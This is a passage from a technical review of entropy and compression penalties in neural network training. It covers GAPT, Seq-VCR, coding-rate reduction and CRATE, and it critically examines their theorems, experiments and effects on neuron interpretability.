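Both models had one dominant direction in every layer shown. In layer 7, it must account for more than 90% of the total squared length in the baseline and more than 99% in the penalized model, assuming that the values follow the paper's unnormalized formula. A very long first-token vector, like those Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found in other models, would produce such values, and so would a large vector shared by all tokens. We can't tell from the published numbers whether one of these was the cause or whether the model really simplified the text's content.

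The improved loss suggests that little useful information disappeared. A model with a loss of 3.15 still distinguishes many contexts, and in layer 7 most of those distinctions probably occupy the remaining 1% of squared length. The penalty therefore seems to have changed the dominant direction's share of squared length much more than what the layer represents.

### Multiplication beyond the training range

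Yu also trained a GPT-2 model from scratch to multiply integers, with each digit as a separate token. The training set contained 10 million equations that multiplied numbers of one to three digits. There were two test sets of 10,000 equations each, one with numbers in the same range and the other with numbers of four to six digits.

| Measure | Baseline | GAPT |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, 1–3 digits | 0.010 | 0.011 |
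| Loss, 4–6 digits | 4.334 | 2.817 |
| Average matrix-based entropy, all layers | 0.218 | 0.115 |

The loss on longer numbers fell by 35%, which Yu takes as support for the theory that lower entropy improves generalization. But a model that guesses uniformly among the ten digits has a loss of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If the losses are in nats, both models did worse than uniform guessing, so neither had learned to multiply longer numbers. The penalized model was just less confident in its wrong answers. Its average probability for the correct token was about 6%, compared with 1.3% for the baseline and 10% for uniform guessing.

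The low loss on short numbers doesn't show that the models had learned a general procedure either. There are only about a million ordered pairs of numbers with up to three digits, so a set of 10 million equations must contain many repeats. Some of the test equations may also be in that set, unless Yu excluded them.

The stopping rule also complicates the comparison. Because the loss on longer numbers was unstable, Yu stopped a run if that loss rose by more than 20% on a separate validation set after iteration 800. The table compares the baseline at iteration 1,085 with GAPT at iteration 898. If more training on short numbers makes a model more confident but less accurate on long ones, GAPT's shorter run gives it an advantage. Yu also acknowledges that GAPT's results on longer numbers varied between runs, so a single pair of results is hard to rely on.

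Entropy also fell in layers without a penalty, by 92% in layer 1 and 45% in layer 11. Residual connections carry a large vector forward into later layers, which could explain the drop in layer 11. Layer 1 comes before the penalized layers, so the model must have learned to prepare the low-entropy arrangement early. Researchers have also tried raising entropy for multiplication, in an experiment covered in the next section.

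### Where the theory fails

Yu's main reason for expecting low entropy to help is a theorem about the generalization gap, the difference between a model's expected loss on new data and its average loss on N training examples. Apart from a constant factor, the theorem bounds the gap by

log N · min_l 2^(α·H(R_l)) / √N,

where H is Shannon entropy in bits and α is some number of at least 1. The bound uses whichever layer has the lowest entropy. The proof has three steps:

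1. It starts from a bound proportional to |X| · log N / √N, where |X| is the number of possible inputs.
2. It replaces |X| with 2^(α·H(X)).
3. It treats a layer's representation as the input to the rest of the network, which turns H(X) into H(R_l).

Yu attributes the starting bound to Shamir, Sabato and Tishby, who in 2010 studied how reliably one can estimate the information bottleneck objective from counts in a sample. Bounding a neural network's prediction loss is a different problem, so the first step would already need more argument.

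Replacing |X| with 2^(α·H) makes α depend on the number of inputs. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely inputs. Their entropy is 10 bits, α can be 1, and the factor 2^(α·H) is 1,024. If one input instead has probability 0.99 and the other 1,023 share the remaining 0.01, the entropy falls to 0.18 bits. But α has to rise to about 55 for the replacement to remain valid, so the factor is still 1,024 and the bound doesn't change. Tightening the bound requires a layer to have fewer distinct representations.

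Even having fewer representations may not help, because the network learns them from the training data. For example, an encoder could memorize a million examples with yes/no labels, give every "yes" example one representation and every "no" example another, and assign new inputs to the two at random. The representation's entropy would be only 1 bit, so the formula would give 0.028 before the constant. But the network would make no errors on the training examples and be wrong on half of the new ones.

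*Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* makes this point formally. It proves that an input variable's entropy H limits the number of examples needed for learning, but that this limit no longer holds when a network learns the compressed representation from the same data. Even where the limit holds, it is very loose. It grows roughly as 2^(2H/ε), where ε is the accepted error, so at ε = 0.1 each extra bit of entropy multiplies it by about a million. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) gives a bound that covers learned representations, but it requires both the representation and the encoder that computes it to be simple, which excludes encoders that memorize.

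### What a one-to-one layer does to the bound

Transformers add a further difficulty, because they almost never give two inputs the same representation. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove this for models like GPT under standard conditions in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. For two different prompts, they consider the squared distance between the final vectors at the last tokens as a function of the model's weights. If all the model's components are analytic (a strong form of smoothness), this function is either zero for every choice of weights or zero only on a set with no volume.

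The proof constructs one set of weights for which the distance is nonzero, so only the second possibility remains. Random initialization therefore gives the two prompts different vectors with probability 1. Gradient descent preserves this property because a training step can stretch or bend the space of weights but almost never flattens a region of that space into a set with zero volume.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six trained models. They compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no identical pair in any layer. Their algorithm exactly recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, from the vectors at every position in one layer of GPT-2 Small.

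A layer that maps inputs one to one has the same Shannon entropy as its inputs, whatever its weights. Yu's theorem therefore gives both models the same bound, so it can't explain why one reached 3.15 and the other 3.31.

The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues may not apply to Yu's model. It requires an analytic activation function such as GELU, and Modded-NanoGPT has used squared ReLU, which isn't analytic at zero. Exact collisions are therefore possible in principle, but a fall in matrix-based entropy isn't evidence that they occurred.

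The bound is also far too large to be informative. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one-token contexts and 0.73 billion independent examples, |X| · log N / √N is about 38, while uniform guessing gives a loss of only 10.8. With two-token contexts, the figure is about 1.9 million. The theorem leaves out a constant, but one small enough to make the two-token bound informative would need its own justification.

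The experiment lowered matrix-based entropy, which neither bounds nor approximates the Shannon entropy in the theorem. Suppose a layer gives 1,024 equally likely tokens the vectors (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) and so on. The vectors all lie along one line, so their matrix-based entropy is zero, but they are all different, so their Shannon entropy is 10 bits. Conversely, if a layer ignores the text and always produces the same 512 orthogonal vectors, one per position, the matrix-based entropy is 9 bits, but the Shannon entropy of the whole sequence of vectors across texts is zero.

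Yu's second theorem states that the language modeling objective is equivalent to the classical information bottleneck. This equivalence relies on I(R;X) equaling H(R) in a deterministic network. But if the network is one-to-one, H(R) is fixed, and all models that predict optimally have the same value of the bottleneck objective. The equivalence then gives no reason to prefer a model with lower matrix-based entropy.

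The theorem also treats the prediction loss as the conditional entropy H(Y|Ŷ), where Y is the actual next token and Ŷ is the prediction, but the two can be very different. Suppose a model always assigns 99% probability to the wrong answer to a yes/no question. Anyone who knows this can work out the right answer from the prediction, so H(Y|Ŷ) is zero, but the prediction loss is 6.64 bits.

None of this disproves the lower validation loss, since GAPT may help for a reason the theory doesn't cover, such as a better path through the space of weights. The theorem concerns the gap between loss on training data and loss on new data, which is usually small when a model trains on web text only once. A gain of 0.16 in such a run would more likely come from faster learning than from less overfitting.

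### Separated clusters and concepts

The result closest to interpretability comes from a toy experiment with two conflicting tasks. Yu took a small two-layer network with random weights θ and chose a change Δ to those weights. A network with weights θ + Δ generated the targets for task 1, and one with weights θ − Δ generated those for task 2, so learning one task tended to undo the other. Each input had ten numbers. In task 1, the first five averaged 1 and the last five averaged 0, and task 2 reversed this.

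| Training | Error, task 1 | Error, task 2 | Entropy, task 1 | Entropy, task 2 | Distance between tasks | Separation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, then task 2 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 2.43 | 2.84 |
| Task 2, then task 1 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 1.86 | 2.33 |
| Both tasks mixed | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 3.66 | 4.11 |
| Both tasks mixed, with GAPT | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 6.64 | 8.08 |

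Training on one task after the other made the network forget the earlier one. Yu compares the compression phase to sleep, which helps animals keep conflicting memories apart. However, GAPT was tested only on mixed data, where ordinary training already prevented the forgetting. With or without GAPT, the network trained on mixed data had an error of 0.03 on each task. GAPT did change the geometry, nearly doubling the separation ratio.

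The paper doesn't define this ratio. If it is the distance between the two groups divided by their typical spread, the table implies a spread of 0.89 with mixed training and 0.82 with GAPT. The groups moved much farther apart but became only slightly tighter.

The entropy penalty can produce this without changing the distances within the groups. Suppose task 1 has examples at (2, 1) and (2, −1), and task 2 has examples at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The centers are 4 apart, each example is 1 away from its center, and each task has a matrix-based entropy of 0.72 bits. Changing every 2 to a 4 doubles the distance between the centers and the separation ratio, and lowers the entropy within each task to 0.32 bits, while the two examples in each task stay as far apart as before.

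Yu describes the result as disentanglement of conflicting memories, but the term has a much stricter meaning for image models. The toy network separated examples by task, which was already obvious from the inputs. Two well-separated groups show that the representation contains one yes/no distinction, but not whether any single neuron represents it or how the network represents differences between examples within a task.

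Clusters could still count as concept structure under a broader definition. If a language model's token vectors formed groups without labels, and people could name what a group's members had in common and predict which new texts would fall into it, the group would represent a concept as a region of activation space. Yu's experiment includes no such test, and the reported language-model results include no clusters of this kind.

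Yu also didn't train probes or sparse autoencoders on the GPT models, or ask people to judge what neurons or directions represent. A successful test has to show lower entropy, preserved prediction and interpretability. The web-text experiment provides reasonable evidence of the first two but none of the third. Yu warns that systems that generalize well but lack transparency could be more dangerous than ones that mostly memorize, and so doesn't assume that compression makes a model interpretable.

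The missing comparison would take fairly little work. A researcher could train probes and sparse autoencoders in the same way on the baseline and the penalized model, then test how well people predict when the features will be active. The activations would need centering and rescaling first, because an autoencoder in layer 7 could otherwise reconstruct more than 99% of their squared length by learning one direction, and score well while missing nearly everything the model represents about the text.

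Rotating a model's representations doesn't change their matrix-based entropy, so there is also no strong reason to expect the penalty to make individual neurons more interpretable. Activation functions and some optimizers treat each neuron separately, which somewhat favors particular axes in a real transformer, but they do this with or without the penalty.

### Replications and related work

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of GAPT or code for it. *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* appeared at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, and Yu revised the paper in October 2025. Yu lists the lack of larger-scale experiments as one limitation, and notes that pretraining improved by under 5%, less than the theory suggests. Yu also suggests that sparse activation might be a better form of compression.

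Compression and generalization can be compared more cleanly in small networks that show grokking, a sudden change from memorizing the training data to generalizing perfectly. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues measured the complexity of such networks in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, using a method based on lossy compression. Complexity first rose in the same way with or without regularization. It then fell in the regularized networks as they began to generalize, but stayed high in the others, which never generalized. The rise and fall resembles Yu's sequence of memorization and compression, although it happened once rather than in cycles. The complexity measure describes the network itself rather than the entropy of its activations, so a network can become simpler in this sense without separating concepts across its neurons.

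## Keeping overall entropy high: multiplication tests and coding-rate reduction

Yu lowered matrix-based entropy and got better predictions, but *Seq-VCR* (Arefin, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2024) adds a training loss that raises it. With this loss and two extra tokens, a small GPT model that had solved no five-digit multiplication problems solved 99.5% of them.

Neither experiment measured interpretability, but anyone who expects lower entropy to produce clear concepts still needs to explain why higher entropy sometimes helps. One possible explanation is that variety within groups of similar inputs has a different effect from variety between groups. Coding-rate reduction is a training objective based on that distinction, and Bai and Ma have scored the neurons of language models whose layers are derived from it.

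### Low entropy in the middle layers

Arefin and colleagues started from GPT-2 Small, a pretrained model with 124 million parameters. On multiplication problems, its matrix-based entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers, and ordinary fine-tuning did not fix this. They call this drop "representation collapse", though it is milder than the complete collapse described earlier, and suspect that it leaves the model unable to store carries and partial results.

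The middle digits of a product depend on the most pairs of input digits. In 12345 × 67890, the last digit depends only on the pair 5 and 0. The fifth digit from the right depends on five pairs, plus any carry from the digits to its right. The models that failed at five-digit multiplication failed on these middle digits.

The drop alone is weak evidence for this explanation. The entropy formula, which Skean and colleagues used, does not center the token vectors, so a single long vector could cause the drop while the other tokens stay as varied as before.

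### The Seq-VCR loss

Seq-VCR stands for Sequential Variance-Covariance Regularization. It adds two terms to the prediction loss:

L = L_pred + (1/(T·d)) Σᵢ Σₖ [ λ₁ · max(0, 1 − √(Cᵢ(k,k) + η)) + λ₂ · Σⱼ≠ₖ Cᵢ(k,j)² ].

T is the number of token positions and d the number of dimensions. Cᵢ is the covariance matrix of the activations at position i, computed across the texts in a training batch, and η is a small constant (0.001). The first term pushes the variance of each dimension up to about 1. The second penalizes covariance between dimensions.

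Suppose a layer has two dimensions and the weights are those used for multiplication, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.004. If every text produces the same vector at some position, both variances are zero and the penalty is 0.97. If half of the texts produce (1, 1) and the other half (−1, −1), the variances are high enough, but the second dimension copies the first, and the covariance term adds a penalty of 0.004. If all four combinations of 1 and −1 are equally common, the penalty is zero. The covariance term grows with the number of dimensions, and would be 8.2 with 2,048 dimensions that all copy one another.

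For GPT-2, the penalty acts on the final layer through a learned linear projection to 2,048 dimensions, which is trained only on the penalty. The projection can satisfy the variance term by magnifying tiny differences between texts. But it can't create new directions of variation, so the covariance term still pushes the layer itself to vary in many directions. The projection can also undo any rotation of the layer, so the penalty doesn't push the layer toward one concept per neuron.

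### What the penalty and the pause tokens did

Arefin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on 808,000 problems for each task. Some versions had two pause tokens between the question and the answer. These tokens carry no information, but they give the model extra positions at which to compute. For comparison, they trained another version on written-out intermediate steps. An answer counts as correct only if every digit is right.

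| Training | Four-digit numbers | Five-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 25% | 0% |
| Pause tokens | 28% | 0% |
| Seq-VCR | 52% | 0% |
| Seq-VCR and pause tokens | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Written-out steps | 100% | 100% |

On five-digit numbers, neither change helped by itself, so higher entropy was not enough. The model probably needed both room to store partial results and extra computation to produce them. Two pause tokens provided enough extra computation, since using four, six or eight made no consistent difference. With pause tokens, the model processed problems at 91% of its ordinary speed, compared with 14% when it wrote out the steps.

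The results by layer fit the explanation less well. With pause tokens, the penalty worked on the first layer (97%) and the last two (98% and 99%), but not on the layers in between, where the entropy was low. Arefin and colleagues note that those layers may need different settings. When they trained GPT-2 Small from scratch, penalizing the last layer gave 3% and penalizing the first gave 97%. Computing the covariance across positions as well as texts raised these scores to 87% and 99%.

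Seq-VCR also raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2-1B, a newer and larger model, from 0% to 97.4% on five-digit multiplication. The model's average entropy was only 10–20% higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. On two other tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list, small models trained from scratch with Seq-VCR did substantially better than ones trained the ordinary way, and mostly did not need the pause tokens.

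The benefit nearly disappears on ordinary language. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-2 Small scored 19.1% with ordinary fine-tuning, 20.2% with Seq-VCR and pause tokens, and 43.7% with written-out steps. When Arefin and colleagues pretrained the model on web text with the penalty, entropy rose by 3–5% and prediction quality stayed about the same.

### Separating latent vectors on Countdown

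Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, found a similar division between puzzles and general text. They paired a language model with a second network, called the coprocessor. It reads the language model's internal state and returns a fixed number of vectors, called latents, which the language model uses when it writes its answer. They hoped each latent would do a different part of the reasoning.

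The latents mostly varied along the same directions. For each latent, the team found the directions that account for at least 97% of its variation across examples, then measured how much of the other latents' variation lay in those directions. The average was 98.7% after training on web text and 93.8% after training on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 65 from 19, 36, 55 and 7 as 55 + 36 − 7 − 19.

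To separate the latents, the team added a penalty on the average squared cosine between each pair:

L_orth = (1/(N(N − 1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ cos²(zᵢ, zⱼ),

where N is the number of latents. This penalty has an exact relationship with matrix-based entropy. For vectors of length 1, the entropy of order 2 is

S₂ = log₂ N − log₂(1 + (N − 1) · L_orth).

With 16 latents, the order-2 entropy is zero if they are all identical, 2.68 bits if the average squared cosine between different latents is 0.1, and 4 bits if they are all at right angles. Lowering L_orth is therefore the same as raising this entropy for each problem.

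With 16 latents and a penalty weight of 3, accuracy on four-number Countdown problems rose from 51.1% to 62.6%. Going from 8 to 16 latents had lowered accuracy without the penalty, but each increase in the number of latents raised it when the penalty was used. In training on web text, however, a higher penalty weight made prediction worse, and on GSM8K accuracy stayed around 30% regardless of the weight.

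Part of the separation may have little to do with a problem's content. The silhouette score, which compares a latent's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group, rose from 0.45 to 0.99. At 0.99, a latent lies on average about a hundred times closer to the same-numbered latent for other problems than to any other group. Giving each latent a fixed direction, regardless of the problem, would be enough to produce this score. However, the overlap in how the latents vary from problem to problem also fell, from 93.8% to 55%, so they probably did specialize to some extent. Coda-Forno and colleagues did not check whether a person could name what any latent represents.

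### Why both directions can help

The table puts these results next to Yu's.

| Experiment | Direction of the entropy change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yu, web text | down about 70% in the penalized layers | prediction loss 4.8% lower |
| Arefin and colleagues, web text | up 3–5% | prediction about the same |
| Coda-Forno and colleagues, web text | penalty pushes the latents' entropy up | prediction worse |
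| Arefin and colleagues, five-digit multiplication | up in the middle layers | accuracy from 0% to 99.5%, with pause tokens |
| Coda-Forno and colleagues, Countdown | penalty pushes the latents' entropy up | accuracy from 51.1% to 62.6% |

Yu's gain on multiplication is compatible with Seq-VCR's because Arefin and colleagues tested Seq-VCR on numbers of the same length as in training, whereas Yu's gain came from longer numbers. Both of Yu's models did worse than uniform guessing on those longer numbers.

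The type of task seems to explain most of the pattern. There are 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, and changing any digit changes the product, so an early layer that merges two inputs has probably lost information the answer requires. In web text, much of the wording has little effect on what comes next, so a model can discard it and still predict well.

The choice of layers might explain the difference. Yu penalized layers 2 to 9 of 12, whereas Seq-VCR worked only near the two ends of the network. Starting from a pretrained model doesn't explain it, because Seq-VCR also worked in a model trained from scratch when it acted on the first layer.

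A single model could also satisfy both penalties, even though they look opposed. Matrix-based entropy compares the tokens within one text, while Seq-VCR compares different texts at the same token position after subtracting their average. Adding the same large vector to every token's representation therefore lowers matrix-based entropy but leaves the Seq-VCR covariances unchanged.

Even with the same measure in the same layer, a change in the total would not tell us which distinctions the model gained or lost. Let G be the group an input belongs to, where inputs in the same group call for the same prediction. Then

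H(Z) = I(Z;G) + H(Z|G).

The first part is the information the representation carries about the group, and the second is the entropy that remains within groups. Suppose eight equally likely inputs fall into two groups of four.

| Representation | Total entropy | Information about the group | Entropy within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate pattern for each input | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| One pattern for each group | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
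| Four patterns, each shared by one input from each group | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

The second representation has the lowest entropy and keeps all the information that matters, while the third has more entropy and is useless. A penalty on total entropy is lowest for the second, but it is also lower for the third than for the first, so only the prediction loss keeps training from favoring the third over the first.

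On this account, lower entropy helped Yu's model because it removed variety within groups, and higher entropy helped with multiplication because it kept groups apart. Nobody has measured variety within groups or separation between them in these experiments. One way to test the account would be to train classifiers to predict the carries from the middle layers of models trained with and without Seq-VCR. If the classifiers are no more accurate on the higher-entropy model, the added variety is probably not the separation between groups that the account requires.

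### Coding-rate reduction

If the groups are known, a training objective can treat the two parts differently. *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations via the Principle of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction* (2020) proposes keeping the whole set of representations spread out while making each group compact. Its measure of spread is the coding rate, an estimate of how many bits it takes to record each vector with an error of about ε:

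R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/(mε²)) · ZZᵀ).

The columns of Z are m vectors with d dimensions. The determinant is larger when the vectors extend in more directions. The estimate treats the vectors as draws from a normal distribution, so it needs no bins and has a usable gradient.

The within-group rate, R_c, applies the same formula to each group separately and averages the results, weighted by group size. *Semantic-based Distributed Learning for Diverse and Discriminative Representations* (2026), which uses the method to train several networks together, describes the group label as side information. Knowing an item's group reduces the number of bits needed to record its vector. Training maximizes this saving, ΔR = R − R_c.

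For a small example, take four vectors in two dimensions, two from group A and two from group B, with ε² = 0.5.

| Arrangement | R | R_c | ΔR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1) | 1.585 | 1.161 | 0.424 |
| Each group has one vector at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1) | 1.585 | 1.585 | 0 |
| All four at (1, 0) | 1.161 | 1.161 | 0 |

In the first row, both diagonal entries of ZZᵀ are 2 and d/(mε²) is 1, so the determinant is 3 × 3 = 9 and R is ½ log₂ 9. For each group alone, that factor is 2 and only one diagonal entry is nonzero, so the determinant is 5 and the rate is ½ log₂ 5. The difference ΔR favors the first row, while a penalty on the overall rate would favor the last, where everything has collapsed.

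ΔR resembles the mutual information between vectors and groups but is not the same quantity. With ε = 0.1, the first arrangement has a ΔR of 2.83 bits, while the mutual information between vectors and a label with two equally likely values cannot exceed one bit. Doubling the length of every vector in the first row also raises ΔR from 0.424 to 1.126 without separating the groups any better, so their length should be fixed.

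Rotating all the vectors doesn't change any of the determinants. Coding-rate reduction therefore specifies which inputs should lie together and which should lie apart, but it doesn't assign concepts to neurons. It also requires the inputs to be grouped, and language modeling data doesn't come with groups.

### How CRATE gets its layers from the objective

*White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) addresses both problems in an architecture called CRATE (Coding RAte reduction TransformEr). It replaces labeled groups with K learned subspaces, each a small set of directions within the full activation space, and adds a term for sparsity. The objective is to maximize

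R(Z) − Σₖ R(UₖᵀZ) − λ‖Z‖₀.

UₖᵀZ is the part of the token vectors that lies in subspace k, and ‖Z‖₀ is the number of nonzero activations. Rotating a sparse representation usually gives it more nonzero activations, so the sparsity term makes the choice of axes matter, as in the earlier example with brightness and size.

CRATE does not add this objective to the training loss. Instead, each layer performs one approximate step of an algorithm that improves the objective, and ordinary training on predictions sets the subspaces and other weights. A layer has two parts:

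1. The compression step tries to reduce the rates within the subspaces. The gradient of these rates leads to an operation much like attention, in which each token moves toward other tokens that resemble it within a subspace. A standard attention head uses three different matrices to compute queries, keys and values, while this one uses a single matrix for all three.

2. The sparse-coding step replaces the usual feed-forward block. It rewrites each token as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary D, starting from zero activations and repeating A ← ReLU(A − η·Dᵀ(DA − Z) − ηλ).

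In the language models described below, η and λ are both 0.1 and the second step runs twice. In the first round, a direction whose inner product with the token is 0.5 gets an activation of 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.04. A direction with an inner product of 0.08 is too weak a match to pass the threshold, because 0.1 × 0.08 − 0.01 is negative and ReLU sets it to zero.

*An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models* (Hu, Zou and Xu, 2024) shows that the compression step can raise the coding rate it is meant to lower. The rate in a subspace is half the sum of log v over certain eigenvalues v, all at least 1. Near 1, log v is roughly (v − 1) − ½(v − 1)². The step's derivation drops the first term and takes a descent step on the second. But the second term decreases as v grows, so the step increases the eigenvalues and therefore the rate. In a simulation with 12 such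 layers and random inputs, the rate rose at every layer.

Bai and Ma describe a weighted version for their language models that also shrinks each token's original vector. This seems to restore something like the missing term, so the criticism may only partly apply to those models. Their code also includes a separate output matrix in the attention step, which the derivation doesn't require.

Hu and colleagues then trained complete CRATE models to classify small images. Before training, the objective improved over roughly the first nine layers, as intended. As training progressed, it got worse at nearly every layer. They suggest that the untrained layers compress too much, and that learning the task involves restoring useful information. When they added the objective to the training loss as a penalty, accuracy improved on both image data sets, so limiting how much the objective worsens during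 training may still help.

### Scoring neurons in CRATE language models

Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, measured interpretability directly. They trained CRATE models with 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12 layers to predict the next token, along with GPT-2 models of the same depth and width. CRATE reuses matrices, so its largest model has 81 million parameters, compared with 124 million for the GPT-2 counterpart. They trained the 12-layer models on 160 billion tokens of the Pile, a large text collection, and the others on 100 billion.

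To score a neuron, one language model (Mistral-7B) reads text excerpts marked with the neuron's activations and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. A second model (LLaMA-2-7B) is given only the explanation and some excerpts, and predicts the activations. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, multiplied by 100. The random-only version tests the explanation on randomly chosen excerpts. The top-and-random version adds excerpts that activate the neuron strongly. A third version, based on a method from Anthropic, uses much shorter excerpts. The table gives average scores, with CRATE first and GPT-2 second.

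| Layers | Random-only | Top-and-random | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 / 8.9 | 3.9 / 8.8 | 10.1 / 14.2 |
| 2 | 7.0 / 2.0 | 8.1 / 4.2 | 11.4 / 10.2 |
| 3 | 8.4 / 1.4 | 9.1 / 3.6 | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| 6 | 6.4 / 3.1 | 8.0 / 5.4 | 10.4 / 8.5 |
| 12 | 5.1 / 2.7 | 6.8 / 6.3 | 8.9 / 8.7 |

CRATE did clearly worse with one layer and better at every other depth. The relative improvement of up to 103% reported in the abstract is a gain of 3.2 points out of 100, on the random-only score at six layers. At 12 layers, CRATE's advantage on the other two scores was half a point or less.

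All of these scores are low, which means that the explanation for the average neuron in either architecture predicts very little of that neuron's behavior. Some individual neurons scored much higher. One in the three-layer CRATE model, which responds to gene expression in biomedical text, scored 44 in one test.

The advantage also depends on the model that predicts the activations. When Bai and Ma replaced LLaMA-2-7B with LLaMA-2-70B, CRATE's average lead on the top-and-random score fell from 3.4 points to 0.2 at two layers and from 4.6 to 1.6 at three, but only from 1.9 to 1.7 at six. The lead almost disappeared at two layers, though Bai and Ma conclude that the choice of predicting model doesn't affect the comparison.

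CRATE predicted text less well than GPT-2. Its loss was 4.06 against GPT-2's 3.83 with one layer, 3.55 against 3.23 with two, and 3.46 against 3.11 with three. If these losses are in nats, the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct token was about 30% lower for the three-layer CRATE model than for the three-layer GPT-2.

Bai and Ma considered whether weaker models get higher scores. A half-trained CRATE model scored lower than the finished one, which is evidence against this. They also compared the 12-layer CRATE model with the 6-layer GPT-2 model, which has almost the same number of parameters, and CRATE scored higher on all three measures. A GPT-2 checkpoint with the same prediction loss as CRATE would have been a better control than either.

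It is also unclear whether compression or sparsity contributed to the gains. The study compares the models' sparsity but not their coding rates, and CRATE's activations were denser than GPT-2's. Bai and Ma respond that the two models' activations aren't equivalent, because CRATE's contain the whole representation, while GPT-2's feed-forward activations contain only what the block adds to it. That is a fair point, but it also means that the scores compare neurons with different functions. Training CRATE with the threshold set to zero would show how much the sparsity term contributes.

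Sparse autoencoders still improved the Anthropic score for both architectures. Bai and Ma report total gains of 34.8 for CRATE and 38.1 for GPT-2. The CRATE figure matches the sum of the gains over all six layers of the three smallest models, which gives an average of 5.8 points per layer. The GPT-2 average is about 6.4 if its figure is also a sum. CRATE's neurons therefore had nearly as much room for improvement as GPT-2's. However, autoencoders slightly lowered CRATE's top-and-random score. Bai and Ma attribute such drops to the autoencoders' very sparse features, which are harder to score in longer excerpts.

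Later work has developed the theory more than it has tested interpretability. Buchanan and colleagues derive a version of CRATE for text from first principles, whereas Bai and Ma had adapted the image model by blocking attention to later tokens. *Towards Interpretable and Efficient Attention* (2025) continues the work of deriving attention from compression. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) instead builds sparsity into a language model by keeping only a fixed number of neurons active in each feed-forward block. It reports an automated interpretability score of 0.866, but this isn't comparable with CRATE's scores unless both models are scored with the same test.

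## Penalizing the range of contexts to which a neuron responds

Bai and Ma changed a language model's architecture and then checked whether its neurons had become easier to explain. A more direct approach is to penalize context entropy during training, which discourages a neuron from responding to many kinds of context.

One way to compute context entropy is to average a neuron's activation in each kind of context, divide each average by their total to get shares, and take the entropy of the shares. A neuron that averages 8 for animals, 1 for colors and 1 for verbs has shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and a context entropy of 0.92 bits.

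Unlike matrix-based entropy, context entropy depends on how concepts line up with neurons. Suppose one neuron responds only to animals and another only to colors, so both have a context entropy of zero. If we rotate the activations by 45 degrees, each neuron responds equally strongly to both (counting negative activations by their size), and each context entropy rises to 1 bit. The penalty therefore favors the original layout, with one concept per neuron. But someone has to choose the kinds of context in advance and label the training data with them.

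### Filters that respond to one object part

Researchers first tried such penalties on image classifiers. Each filter in a classifier's convolutional layers slides over the image and produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, that shows how strongly each location matches the filter's pattern. In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) wanted each filter in the highest layers to respond to one part of one kind of object, whereas an ordinary filter might respond to both a cat's head and its legs.

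For an n × n feature map, they define n² positive templates, each with a single peak at a different location, and one negative template for a map with no activity. The loss for a filter is −I(X;T), where X is the feature map and T is the template it matches. This splits into three terms:

−H(T) + H(positive or negative | X) + P(positive) · H(location | X).

The first term is constant. The second is low when the feature map shows clearly whether the image belongs to the filter's category. The third is an average over images, and it is low when the filter's activity in each image is concentrated in one place. If a filter responds equally to both of a cat's eyes, for example, there are two equally likely locations and the spatial entropy is 1 bit. Using a separate filter for each eye would reduce it to zero.

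An advantage of this loss over a penalty on per-neuron entropy is that it penalizes dead filters. A filter whose output never changes has the lowest possible per-neuron entropy, but its feature map carries no information about the template, so the loss, −I(X;T), is at its maximum.

The training images had labels for categories but not for parts. The method assigns each filter to the category whose images activate it most, then pushes its activation toward zero on all other images.

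To check the result, Zhang and Wu's team compared the strongest 0.5% of each filter's activations with hand-drawn outlines of body parts. A filter matched a part in an image if the overlap between the area it activated on and the part was more than 20% of their combined area. Its score is the share of images in which it matched the part it matched most often. The table gives average scores for networks that each learned to recognize one kind of animal.

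| Network | Part score, ordinary | Part score, filter loss | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, filter loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 | 95.4% | 93.9% |
| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 | 96.8% | 94.2% |
| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 | 97.7% | 95.5% |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 | 98.7% | 95.4% |

VGG-16's error rate more than tripled, from 1.3% to 4.6%. But networks that learned several categories at once did better with the filter loss on both measures. In one comparison, VGG-M's accuracy rose from 81.9% to 88.0%.

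The outlines played no role in training, so the part score is an independent measure in that respect. However, the method also multiplies each feature map by its best template, which erases all activity more than about a quarter of the map's width from the peak. Zhang and colleagues computed the scores after this masking. A compact patch of activity is more likely to overlap well with a compact part such as a head, so the masking may account for some of the gain. The modified networks also had an extra layer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the two entropy terms.

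### Training for and against class selectivity

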